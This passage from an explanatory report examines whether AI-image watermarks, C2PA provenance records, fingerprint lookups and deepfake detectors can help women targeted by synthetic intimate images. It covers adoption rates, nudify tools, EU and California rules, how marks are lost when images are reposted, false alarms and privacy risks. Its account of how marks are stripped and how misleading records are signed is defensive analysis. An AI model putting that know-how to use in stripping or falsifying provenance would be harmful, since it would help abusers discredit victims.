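The coin-flip assumption also needs testing. The bits that Kazempourradi and colleagues read from 85 unmarked images were consistent with it, though they say this cannot prove it. TrustMark, one of the methods they tested, has its own detector, which reports a mark whenever the bits form a valid codeword, whatever the expected key. Depending on the version, it wrongly reported a mark on 5.9% to 15.3% of the unmarked images. If a platform treated that signal as proof of AI, it could tell a woman whose real photograph had leaked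 that the picture was synthetic. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend testing for the expected key instead, which avoids this problem.

### What a missing mark means

When a checker finds no mark, the result is little help in determining where an image came from. The image may be a real photograph, it may come from a generator that never marks its output, or it may have lost its mark. OpenAI says its own images may predate its marks or come from a product that doesn't add them, so it treats a negative result from its checker as inconclusive.

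How much a missing mark shows depends on how many fakes carry marks. If 100 of 200 disputed intimate images are fake, and 10 of the fakes but none of the real images carry a readable mark, then 90 of the 190 unmarked images are fake, or 47%. That is barely lower than the 50% for all the disputed images. If 90 of the fakes carried marks, only 10 of the 110 unmarked images would be fake, or 9%, so a viewer would have good reason to take an unmarked image as real.

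As more generators mark their output, women whose fakes carry marks gain better evidence, but women whose fakes come from tools that add none become harder to believe. The relevant figure for a victim is how many of the tools used for abuse add marks. The rate among mainstream generators could mislead her friends if they assume that any AI picture would have been marked.

If most cameras signed their photographs, an unsigned nude would look suspect, and a victim could point out that it had no camera record. IPTC hopes that people will one day treat a missing record as a warning. The NSA and its partners argue that a missing record should not lower trust by itself, since people may withhold one for privacy. Before a missing record could serve as a warning, provenance tools would have to cover every piece of content, real or synthetic, and hosts everywhere would have to preserve the records,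 according to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026). So far Google's Pixel phones and some professional cameras from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony can sign photographs.

The NSA and its partners also suggest that a person who always signs their pictures makes it harder for others to pass off a fake as theirs. This may work for an official whose office publishes every photograph, but it helps much less when a woman is accused of posing for a private picture, because viewers wouldn't expect it to carry her usual signature.

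### Which generators mark their output

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) provides the best evidence on how widely image generators mark their output. The researchers chose 50 widely used generators from search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They made at least two pictures with each, one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or of a flood in Maastricht if the generator refused to depict Trump. They then read the documentation and any available code, extracted the metadata, and ran the public watermark detectors they could find.

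Nineteen of the 50 systems, or 38%, added some machine-readable mark. Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark, with Google's Gemini using both. In five cases the watermark appeared in only some of the images. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their output, compared with only three of the 15 that offered someone else's model under their own brand. Nudify sites look much more like the second group. The audit could have missed watermarks whose owners keep the detector private, as Meta did, although it also counted watermarks stated in the documentation.

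*AI Watermarking* (2026) lists only Google, Meta and Amazon as having deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025, although the audit had also found one in Stability AI's DreamStudio. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that its images would carry SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, alongside the C2PA manifests it had attached since 2024. It also opened a site where anyone can check a picture for both. Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach manifests too, according to IPTC.

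Even these companies leave gaps. OpenAI does not mark images that developers make with some older models it plans to retire, and coverage of its models on Microsoft's cloud varies. Its checker tests only for OpenAI's marks, so a victim who doesn't know which tool made a picture may have to try several companies' checkers.

### The tools used for abuse

The 2026 research on nudify tools offers strong hints about whether they mark their images, but did not measure it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that the tools typically run on Stable Diffusion or Flux, image models that anyone can download. In their audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested five demonstration pages on Hugging Face, all for versions of these two models, and detected no mark in any of the images. The companies behind both models use a freely available watermarking program in some of their products, but the researchers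 could not find its mark in many of the other services that relied on the same models. A site operator can leave out a watermarking program that runs on the finished picture.

Many people who make these images skip the websites. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in a 4chan community devoted to fake intimate images. Three quarters of the requests for resources were for tools to make images independently, such as models and the small add-on files that adapt a model to one person's likeness. Users reacted well to those files but much less warmly to commercial nudify products, whose links drew negative reactions 30% of the time. People who make fakes on their own computers have good reason to leave a mark off.

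Some abusive images are made with tools from companies that mark their output. In the same 4chan data, Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions and Stable Diffusion for 11.7%. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which maps the technologies behind these images, cites a *Wired* report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. A woman targeted that way today has the best chance of finding a mark, because OpenAI and Google now add watermarks. xAI's image generator attached metadata when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested it. The companies most likely to mark images also tend to refuse the most explicit requests, which drives users towards the tools least likely to mark them.

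None of this evidence shows what share of abusive images carry marks, which is the first term in the chain. Medeiros and colleagues studied text, not images. Ding and colleagues worked from published sources, and the institute kept none of the abusive material it came across. Mai and colleagues cite a study that asked 155 face-swap services to put faces onto nude images, and 70% complied. Researchers could measure the share directly by using the same method, with the consent of the adults pictured, and checking each result for a manifest or a known watermark. They would need legal advice first, because testing these tools can create unlawful material. Until someone does this, a low share is the reasonable guess, based mainly on what the sites are built from and what their operators want.

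### Photographs that are partly real

Checking even a marked image can give a confusing result, because a nudified picture is usually a real photograph with a generated body. Mai and colleagues note that face swaps and inpainting (where a model fills in a chosen area) both start from an existing picture.

A manifest can describe such a mixture in principle. If the original photo carried a signed record and the editing tool added to it, the history would show a camera picture followed by an AI edit. This works only if the camera signs its photos, the tool preserves and extends the record, and the perpetrator leaves it in place. A watermark usually gives less detail. OpenAI cautions that its signals show only that one of its tools processed a picture, not how much the tool changed or whether the user started with an uploaded photograph.

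A viewer who recognises the woman's real living room in a marked fake may doubt the mark, thinking that an AI picture would have invented the room too. An authentic intimate photo could also pick up a genuine AI mark if someone used a generator to brighten it or change the background. A man who had leaked a real picture of his former partner could then point to the mark and say the picture was only a fake. Officers who already treat fakes as less serious, as Julie and Laura found, might drop the case.

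Better watermarks could narrow the problem. The Watermark Anything Model, one of the methods that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, can separate the marked regions of an image from the unmarked ones and read different keys from small areas. If a nudify tool used it, a checker could show that the mark covered only the body. For most victims, comparing the fake with the original photograph is probably stronger, and it needs no mark. If a woman has the photograph that the perpetrator started from, she can show that the face, pose and background are the same but the clothes are gone. This doesn't help if the maker used several pictures of her or generated a new scene.

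### Laws that require marks

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including images, in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial or manipulated. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but the Act does not specify a technique or a minimum level of performance. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

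The duty began on 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, as Kazempourradi and colleagues explain. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), published in September, describes every generator serving Europe as already bound, which was not yet true of the older systems. The December deadline has now passed too.

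According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the duty falls on the provider of a system, meaning the company that offers an app or website under its own name, including companies outside the EU whose services people use there. Free and open-source systems are not exempt. A nudify site open to European visitors is therefore bound, even if it runs on a model developed by someone else. The model's developer is not bound, because the rule covers systems and not models. The person who types the request is not bound either, and when someone runs a downloaded model on his own computer, there may be no provider to whom the duty applies. Where a small developer shares a model through a platform such as Hugging Face, Rijsbosch and colleagues find it hard to say whether the developer or the platform is responsible.

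Article 50(4) also requires anyone who deploys a system that makes deepfakes to disclose that the results are artificial, which Rijsbosch and colleagues read as requiring a visible notice in the picture. But the Act defines a deepfake as something that would falsely appear authentic. The picture of Al-Khatahtbeh with a slur on her forehead might fall outside that definition because nobody would believe it. The duty therefore reflects the view that the wrong lies in deception, and it offers little to women whose fakes fooled no one.

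Enforcement looks weak, including against nudify sites, where it matters most. *Watermarks Without Verification*, which concentrates on text, counts roughly 190 signatories to a code of practice that commits them to providing detection systems. It adds that Article 50 requires no shared test or independent audit, so outsiders may not test even a signatory's mark. Few nudify sites appear to follow a comparable British rule, which has required sites that host pornography to verify visitors' ages since July 2025. In April 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that only two of the 163 nudify sites it could reach from Britain had measures to check that users were over 18. Many operators also share hosting and take payment through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes them hard to find and fine.

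California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and later postponed to August 2026, covers generators that are publicly available in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. It requires them to put a hidden disclosure in their images and offer a free tool to detect it. The busiest nudify site in the institute's count drew more than nine million visitors a month, so the largest sites could meet the threshold. Most of the 181 sites probably would not, since the average was about 220,000 monthly visitors, and neither would someone running a model on a home computer.

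Other laws ban the tools outright. England and Wales made it an offense in 2026 to create or supply a generator meant for non-consensual intimate images, and Minnesota forbids websites from letting users nudify identifiable people. Where such a ban applies, a duty to mark images adds little, because an operator already breaking the ban would also have to be willing to mark its illegal images, each of which could then be used as evidence against it.

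## What survives reposting, and what a surviving mark can prove

Suppose a man asks a mainstream image tool to put a colleague in a bikini, and the tool attaches a C2PA manifest and hides a watermark in the pixels. He posts the picture in a group chat, where someone takes a screenshot and puts it on a forum. Other users add captions and pass it on. By the time the woman sees it, the manifest has almost certainly gone. The watermark may still be there, depending on how the tool embedded it and how people altered the picture.

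### From the first upload to the forum

The manifest is usually the first mark to be lost. Many platforms delete it with the rest of the metadata when someone uploads a picture. Even if a platform keeps the manifest, verification typically fails because the platform has shrunk and recompressed the picture. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, quotes Michael Lampe of OpenAI calling the loss of metadata "the key blocker" to making different companies' systems work together. An AI label that TikTok added at upload may remain, but it is attached to the post and does not carry over to a screenshot.

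Watermarks survive this step better. Kazempourradi and colleagues marked 85 photographs using 25 combinations of watermarking method and strength, then applied 14 routine changes to the marked copies. They work for a company that develops provenance software, though it made none of the methods they tested. After JPEG compression at a common quality setting, 20 of the 25 combinations kept at least 95% of their bits. The weakest, an older method from a free watermarking library, kept 51.8%, about what guessing would give.

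A checker can confirm an expected key from a damaged mark more easily than it can read an unknown one. At its best-balanced setting, PixelSeal, which had the best overall score in the benchmark, kept 98.8% of its bits after compression. Every picture passed the test for the expected key, but only 32% had all 256 bits correct. A company checking for one particular key would succeed, while an investigator who found the picture on a forum would usually read a key with a few wrong bits, and someone would have to compare it with every key the company had issued. TrustMark repairs such errors, and one version at its default strength recovered every key exactly after the same compression.

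Cropping damaged the watermarks more than compression did. When the picture was cropped to its middle quarter, TrustMark's bits were no more accurate than guesses, while 96% of the Watermark Anything Model's bits were still correct.

A screenshot is a new file, so it never had a manifest. Whether the watermark survives depends partly on what else is on the screen. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* imitated a screenshot by shrinking each picture, compressing it and enlarging it again, and each of the 500 pictures kept at least 90% of its watermark bits. Kazempourradi and colleagues pasted each picture into a template of a screen, and the watermark failed. The two tests used different watermarks, so the comparison is loose, and neither used screenshots from real phones. People take both kinds of screenshot, some trimmed to the picture and others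 with the chat and the phone's buttons around it.

All these tests of watermarks cover ordinary handling, and a determined person can remove a mark.

### Finding the record again

A manifest that a platform has stripped from a file may still exist on a server. For soft binding to work, the company that made the picture has to store a copy of the manifest in a repository and index it by a watermark key, a fingerprint or both. Someone who has only the picture can then submit it to a lookup service, which reads the key from the pixels or computes the fingerprint, searches the index and returns the manifest. In September 2026 the standard's list of accepted methods included 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints.

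The company has to add a watermark before it releases the picture, but the key then points straight to the record. A fingerprint requires no change to the picture, but the service must compare the picture's fingerprint with every one in the registry and decide which are close enough to count as a match. Both methods work only if somebody has stored the record. Kaye and Dixon found few repositories in 2025 and concluded that many manifests might exist only inside the files that carry them. A nudify site that doesn't want to mark its pictures has even less reason to register them.

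Kazempourradi and colleagues tested the two methods on the same altered copies to see how well they complement each other. They used a registry of 98,985 product photographs and altered marked pictures in 35 ways, including compression, captions, rotation and pasting onto another photograph. TrustMark's key survived in 62% of the copies. A fingerprint computed with DINOv2, an openly available vision model, identified 61%. At least one of the two methods worked on 69%.

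Together, the watermark and fingerprint covered 69% of copies. If they failed independently, they would cover about 85%, because both would fail on only about 15% (0.38 × 0.39). But they tend to fail on the same copies, such as large crops, strong rotations and pictures pasted into a screen. In milder cases, one method can work where the other fails. The watermark did better with emoji, overlaid text and simulated re-photographing, while the fingerprint survived meme-style captions, added borders and slight rotation. A stronger fingerprint raised the combined figure to 78%, but its makers trained it on data licensed only for non-commercial use.

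The 69% is an average that counts every kind of change equally, and nobody knows how often each happens to abusive images, so it is not the chance that a given victim's picture will lead back to its record. That chance is probably much higher for a picture that has only passed through a few chat apps, and much lower for one that has spread as framed screenshots. Product photographs on white backgrounds are also a poor stand-in for pictures of people.

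How much the missing 31% matters depends on what the victim needs. If she wants to convince her friends, the mark has to be readable in the copy they see. An investigator may need only one copy with a readable mark, from any source, because it is easy to show that the others are the same picture. Saving the earliest version she can find, as a file rather than a screenshot, gives the victim the best chance of preserving the mark.

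### False alarms and wrong records

A lookup can also return a record that belongs to another picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their fingerprint threshold so that an unregistered picture would match any given entry about once in ten million comparisons. That means roughly one false match per hundred unregistered pictures searched in a database of about 99,000 entries, and about one per search in a database of ten million. A service as busy as Grok was in early 2026 would reach ten million entries within weeks. A wrong match could attach the record of an AI image to a real leaked photograph. To reduce the standard's harms, C2PA (2024) recommends that a person check every match made through soft binding.

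TrustMark's own detector has a related problem with false alarms. It raised at least one on 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked photographs, each checked once untouched and three times after a routine change. The false alarms come from the error correction that makes TrustMark robust. The detector repairs any string of bits close enough to a valid one, and some random strings are that close by chance. In a larger test on altered pictures that had never carried a mark, it raised false alarms in 2.7% of 18,000 checks.

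That rate matters because so few abusive images are likely to carry marks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 disputed pictures carry a real TrustMark key. If the detector finds the mark in 62% of those and wrongly reports one in 2.7% of the rest, it raises 31 correct alarms and about 26 false ones. Some false alarms would be on unmarked fakes, where the conclusion that the picture is fake would be right by luck, but others would be on real photographs. The false alarms would also hurt a woman whose fake does carry a mark, because a defence lawyer could point out that nearly half of the detector's alarms are false.

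The remedy is to look up the decoded key before trusting it. TrustMark's keys have 61 bits, so there are about 2.3 billion billion possible keys. If false keys are spread evenly, the chance that a given false key matches any of a billion registered keys is less than one in a billion. This works only if the company keeps a registry and lets outsiders, or at least the police, query it.

### When the record and the watermark disagree

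Sometimes a picture's signed record and its watermark both survive and contradict each other. C2PA does not require the software that signs a picture to state that AI made it, or to look for an existing watermark first. C2PA (2024) lists the use of legitimate tools to add misleading records as a possible harm, and rates its likelihood as moderate to high.

*Authenticated Contradictions* tested this with 500 AI-generated pictures, each with a 256-bit watermark. The researchers signed one set of copies with a manifest that listed AI generation, and another with a manifest that listed only an editing step. Both manifests were cryptographically valid. The researchers also submitted one picture to a public checking site, which displayed it as human-edited when it carried the editing-only manifest.

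Their proposed check tests whether the image file has a valid manifest, whether the manifest lists AI generation, and whether at least 75% of the watermark bits match the expected key. The results place each image in one of the states below.

| Signed record | AI watermark | Result of the joint check | Use to the person shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | Not found | No evidence | None |
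| None, or invalid | Found | Sign of AI, with no history | Supports her denial |
| Valid, lists AI | Found | Consistent | Strongest support |
| Valid, omits AI | Found | Contradiction | Supports her denial and casts doubt on the record |
| Valid | Not found | Treated as authentic | Harmful if the picture is a fake |

The check correctly sorted all 3,500 pictures the researchers tested, 2,000 of which had contradictory marks. Some of those 2,000 had first been compressed, slightly cropped or put through the imitation screenshot. The set-up helped a lot, because the researchers used one strong watermark, knew its key and controlled the signing. The unmarked pictures were also AI-generated, so the result does not show how the check would perform on real photographs.

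They also did not test the last state in the table, which matters most for victims. Someone could make a fake with a nudify tool that adds no watermark, then open it in an editing app that signs its output. The file would then have a valid record and no watermark, and the check would class it as authentic. The rule does not check the record's contents at this point, so even a picture whose record lists AI generation would be classed as authentic if its watermark was gone. Anyone building such a tool should change that rule. They should also avoid treating every contradiction as proof of a fake, since real photographs can pick up AI marks too.

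The researchers suggest that C2PA require signing software to check for watermarks before it issues a record. That would prevent some contradictions, but only for watermarks the software could read.

### What a mark can prove about the maker

A manifest that survives, or that a lookup finds, usually gives both the tool and the time of signing, while a watermark alone usually identifies only the company or tool. If a woman posted a holiday photograph at noon and a tool signed the fake at 12:20, she can use the signing time to show that the fake came after the original, and the police know which minutes of the company's logs to request.

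Neither mark normally names the user, and this is deliberate. *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, a set of slides from WITNESS, a human rights organisation in the coalition, quotes the principle that the standard must not require anyone's identity. Creators who want credit can attach a verified identity through a separate scheme, but a man making a fake of his colleague is unlikely to do so.

Investigators could trace a mark to a person only if the company kept logs connecting each picture to an account, the account led to a real person, and a court or police force could compel the company to answer. That person might not be the one who posted the picture, and posting is often what the law punishes.

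There appears to be no documented case of a watermark or signed record leading police or a court to the maker of a synthetic intimate image. The known cases relied on ordinary evidence. In May 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrests of two men accused of publishing such images in violation of the Take It Down Act, a recent federal law. *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (Offenhartz, 2026) identifies them as Cornelius Shannon, 51, and Arturo Hernandez, 20. Hernandez allegedly posted 113 albums of pictures and videos of about 50 women, including former classmates, according to Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* (2026).

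FindLaw describes how agents found Hernandez even though he used anonymous emails and account names. He had used similar handles on several sites. An Instagram account that gave his name also included an email address associated with the uploads, and the IP address behind the posts matched the town where he went to high school. All of this evidence concerns how he posted the images, and agents could have found it whichever tool he had used to make them.

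The FBI has obtained an AI company's logs in at least one case. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* quotes an affidavit in which the FBI describes receiving the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos. The woman in the videos closely resembled the wife of the man the affidavit calls the victim. The suspect, Tuck, also allegedly used Grok to write a complaint about the husband, which was then sent to the husband's employer. The case shows that xAI had kept the prompts and that the FBI could obtain them, but not that the logs revealed an unknown maker, because the prompts could equally have confirmed a suspicion agents already had.

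A mark would help most when investigators have a picture but no suspect, because it could lead them to the account used to make it. When they already suspect someone, they can ask a company for that person's account history without a mark. Many cases will be of this kind, since people who make these images often know the woman in them, and the mark would then mainly serve as corroboration. If the FBI found a watermark in a posted picture and a matching entry in a suspect's account history, he would have a hard time arguing that the picture came from someone else.

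The lack of cases is only weak evidence that marks cannot help. OpenAI added watermarks to its images only in May 2026, and prosecutions take time. Courts may also be slow to rely on these records. In its harms assessment, C2PA notes that the standard's designers did not intend it for legal procedures, though it may come up in them. It also warns that courts could come to expect technical proof and ask witnesses to authenticate pictures more often. That would add to the burden on victims like those Flynn and colleagues interviewed, who already felt that proving a fake was up to them.

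### What the records can expose

A record detailed enough to trace an abuser can also expose other people. Kaye and Dixon note that tools can write GPS coordinates, altitude, date, time and camera model into a C2PA record. By design, every system that handles the file can read everything in the record that hasn't been redacted, so companies may see far more than the short label shown to viewers.

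The coalition's table of harms rates the loss of anonymity as high in both severity and likelihood. One of its examples is a human rights activist who accidentally leaves a location in a file and then becomes a target. A woman hiding from a violent former partner would face the same risk if her phone signed the location into a picture taken at her new home. Platforms that strip metadata currently give her some accidental protection.

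Soft binding could take that protection away. C2PA warns that a lookup may find an earlier version of a manifest containing details that its owner has since deleted. A stalker could look up the history of a woman's holiday photograph using the same service that helps victims look up the history of fakes. C2PA recommends that software makers let people opt in, preview what a record will contain, delete it from repositories and decide whether others can search for it. Kaye and Dixon caution that real products could override these protections, and someone in hiding has little way of knowing whether her software does.

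Even a record without a name can link a person's accounts. If a phone signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone who compares two files can tell that they came from the same signer, so a picture on a woman's new anonymous account could lead back to her old one. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares four approaches to this problem. A certificate under a pseudonym still lets viewers link the files. A fresh certificate for each picture prevents that, but the issuer can still connect them. Two more advanced methods hide the link from both viewers and the issuer. The C2PA specification does not yet support one of them and supports the other only with qualifications, though Paquin has built prototypes of both.

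Publishing fingerprints in the manifest can reveal part of what an image shows. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a program to rebuild small thumbnails from fingerprints alone. The colours, layout and type of object were recognisable, and with the fingerprint that revealed the most, the thumbnail matched the right picture out of 5,000 in 1.9% of cases, 95 times the rate expected by chance. Even a blurred reconstruction of a nude could be an intrusion. Scrambling the fingerprint with a secret key reduced the success rate to chance for attackers without the key, so the researchers advise companies to publish only scrambled or meaningless identifiers.

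The same trade-off applies to tracing. C2PA's list of potential harms includes AI tools that require people to sign in and then write their identity into the picture's record. That would give a victim the maker's name at once, but it would also put every ordinary user's name into every picture they shared. A random number that only the company could connect to an account, and only under a court order, would give the police most of the same help with less harm to other users' privacy.

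A surviving record could make things worse for a woman whose real intimate photograph leaks. If her phone had signed the picture, the record could show that a camera took it, and perhaps when and where. She could then no longer plausibly tell her employer it was fake.

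## Detectors for images that carry no mark

Most tools people use for abuse probably add no mark, so a woman who wants to show that an image is fake may have to rely on a detector. Current detectors do worst on photographs with one altered region, which is what a nudify tool usually produces.

### How a detector reaches a score

Developers build a detector by training a neural network on many photographs and AI-generated images until its output is close to 1 for generated images and close to 0 for photographs. Image generators leave faint, regular patterns in the fine detail of a picture, and many detectors learn to pick these up. According to *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), a detector trained on one generator often misses the output of others, and resizing or compressing a picture destroys the patterns. Newer detectors are more robust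 because they train a small classifier on the descriptions produced by a large vision model that already describes pictures well.

A detector scores each image from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the image is fake, because that chance also depends on how common fakes are among the images people check. Whoever runs the detector sets a threshold, often 0.5, and treats any image that scores above it as synthetic. A higher threshold flags fewer real photographs but misses more fakes.

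Moving the threshold helps only if fakes tend to score higher than photographs. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

### Scores on images from the wild

The most demanding recent test, *WildAIGC-Bench*, uses images that had already circulated online. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 24 detection systems on 600 images that AI had generated or edited and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They found the fakes through news sites, fact-checkers and social posts, and included only those with evidence that AI had made or altered them, such as the creator's disclosure or the original photograph.

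Ten of the systems were purpose-built visual detectors, which on average caught 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. All ten did worse than on older tests. PE-518's balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of fakes caught and the share of photographs accepted) fell from an average of 95% across eight earlier test sets to 61%. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.57, so no threshold would have made it accurate. *Déjà VAE* (2026) also shows that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work in practice.

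Fact-checkers tend to write about convincing fakes, so the images in Yu and colleagues' collection are probably harder to detect than a random sample of AI images. But people who use nudify tools also want convincing pictures, so those pictures may be similarly hard to detect.

General-purpose AI models that can read images did better, catching 52% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagging 6% of the photographs. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. Some of this advantage came from context. Kimi-K3 judged a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames to be fake partly because the sign had survived the fire. When the researchers cropped 126 posts to the picture alone, removing captions and visible AI logos, the general models' detection rate fell by 13 percentage points. A nude of a private person has no public record to check it against, so these models' advantage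 would probably shrink on such images.

The evidence on compression is mixed. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined five detectors and misclassified 106 of 2,000 images. Those images were more heavily compressed, at a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36 for the rest. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025), Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues trained their detectors on repeatedly compressed images, and the detectors lost almost no performance when the test images were compressed. Accuracy also depends heavily on the detector. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), Yu and colleagues tested ten purpose-built detectors on a new set that includes images sent through platforms and recaptured from screens. The weakest caught 15% of the fakes and the strongest 82%.

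Some platforms already run detectors on a large scale. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes one that reached 86% accuracy on a public test set called Chameleon. That figure may overstate the detector's accuracy on other images, since PE-518 scored 91% on Chameleon but only 61% on Yu and colleagues' images. The platform checks only posts with more than 500 views, a threshold that a fake passed around one school might never reach. It uses the results to show fewer posts from accounts that publish a lot of AI content.

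### Photographs with a generated body

A detector trained on wholly generated images has less evidence to use when most of the picture is a real photograph. Pandolfini and colleagues tested three such detectors on about 337,000 partly regenerated pictures and 31,000 unaltered ones. When the edit covered less than 5% of the image, the detectors did little better than guessing. They improved once it covered more than 20%, but the best detector matched its performance on wholly generated images only when the edit covered about 65%. An edit that replaces a woman's body might cover a third of a portrait but only a few percent of a group photograph.

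The editing tool seemed to matter as well. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on edits made with one version of Stable Diffusion and 0.67 on edits made with another. On edits made with three versions of Flux, it scored between 0.41 and 0.45, which means it rated them as more genuine than real photographs slightly more often than not. Nudify sites typically run on one of these two model families. But the Flux edits covered only 5.5% of the picture on average, against 37% for the Stable Diffusion version that was easiest to detect, so the test cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the edit's size.

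Yu and colleagues also found the original photographs for 20 edits. A system passed a pair if it accepted the original and rejected the edit. Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, passing eight of the 20 pairs, and PE-518 passed none.

### Tests on sexual images

The closest thing to a test on sexual images used material from 4chan. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected media posted to the site's Adult Requests board over 41 days in early 2026 and ran the sexual images through a commercial detector from Hive AI, which flagged 13,539 as AI-generated. They considered the detector ineffective on "undress" edits, in which only the clothed areas change, so they trained their own classifier for those. It flagged another 2,363 images, 15% of the combined total.

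Their classifier made no mistakes on the 42 test images, but this may mean little. They trained and tested it on 103 photographs and undressed versions of them. The people in the originals were presumably dressed, so the classifier could have got every answer right by learning to recognise nudity. If it did, it would also flag genuine nudes as fake. Cui and colleagues do not report how often either tool made that mistake.

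There appears to be no published test of a detector on both authentic and synthetic nudes of adults that reports false positive and false negative rates. Mai and colleagues say research on this kind of imagery is sparse, partly because of legal barriers to testing and the toll on researchers. *BODYBENCH* (2026), which tests ways of protecting photographs against nudify tools, uses 648 generated, clothed adults instead of real people. A detector test would also need genuine nudes from consenting volunteers to measure false positives.

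### What people can see for themselves

People are not much better than detectors. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), 136 people without forensic training each judged 20 pictures of the sort that parties submit in small civil disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Half the pictures were AI-generated. Participants judged 65% correctly, rejecting 36% of the real photographs and accepting 35% of the fakes. On pictures from the two strongest generators, they did no better than chance. The slowest fifth of answers were right 61% of the time and the fastest fifth 72%, probably because people took longer over the hard ones.

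Pavão (2025) chose difficult portraits for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and 165 people scored 54% on average. People recognised 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025). Results for individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, so the choice of pictures may explain much of the difference between studies.

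Training seems to help. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) found that 30 minutes of instruction improved American government analysts' judgement. But a victim's colleagues won't have had the training, and none of these studies shows how well people judge a nude of someone they know.

### What the errors add up to

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 intimate images are in dispute and 700 of them are synthetic. A detector catches 85% of the synthetic images (595) and wrongly flags 10% of the 300 real ones (30). It classes the other 375 as real, but 105 of those (28%) are synthetic, and the people shown in them would be told the images are genuine.

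If π is the share of disputed images that are fake, *s* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* the share of real photographs it wrongly flags, then the share of "real" verdicts that are wrong is

(1 − *s*)π / [(1 − *s*)π + (1 − *f*)(1 − π)].

In the example this is 0.105 / 0.375, or 0.28. The rates in the example are generous. The table also applies rates that researchers measured on news pictures and photographs of damaged goods, so these rows are illustrative too.

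| Who or what checks | Fakes caught, of 700 | Real photos wrongly flagged, of 300 | Images classed as real | Fakes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 595 | 30 | 375 | 105 (28%) |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, from Yu and colleagues | 420 | 5 | 575 | 280 (49%) |
| Untrained people, from Tan and colleagues | 458 | 107 | 435 | 242 (56%) |
| Average purpose-built detector, from Yu and colleagues | 193 | 35 | 772 | 507 (66%) |

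Overall, 70% of the images were fake. Among those the average purpose-built detector classified as real, 66% were fake, so an employer learns almost nothing from a "real" result.

A "fake" verdict is more reliable. At these rates, Gemini-3.8-Flash would be right 99% of the time when it labeled an image fake, and the average purpose-built detector would be right 85% of the time. Tan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in four general AI models, which correctly identified all 200 real photographs but missed more than half of the fakes.

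Even a "fake" verdict is less reliable if most of the disputed images are genuine. If only 100 of the 1,000 were synthetic, the illustrative detector would flag 85 fakes and 90 real photographs, so just over half of its "fake" verdicts would be wrong. Nobody knows the proportion, and it probably differs between a school where a nudify app is spreading and a law office that handles images leaked by clients' former partners.

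### Who pays for which mistake

When a detector classifies a fake as real, the woman in it may be worse off than if nobody had checked, because her manager now has what looks like a neutral finding against her denial. When a detector flags a genuine leaked photograph as fake, the error may help the woman in it if her manager drops the matter, but hurt her if the police drop it because they treat fakes as less serious.

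Employers have the least need to know whether an image is real. Either way, someone has probably spread it without the pictured woman's consent, and she has usually done nothing that concerns her job. An employer loses very little by not running a detector, but a fake wrongly labelled real could get her dismissed.

If a detector wrongly labels a fake nude as real, school staff may discipline the girl it shows for taking and sending it, and stop looking for the classmate who made it. Labelling a real picture as fake could be more dangerous, because a real picture of a child may mean that someone is grooming or blackmailing her. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that sorting real material from synthetic delays investigators' response to children who are being abused. A school does better to report the picture straight away to the police or a child-protection service,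 and uploading it to a detector could itself be unlawful.

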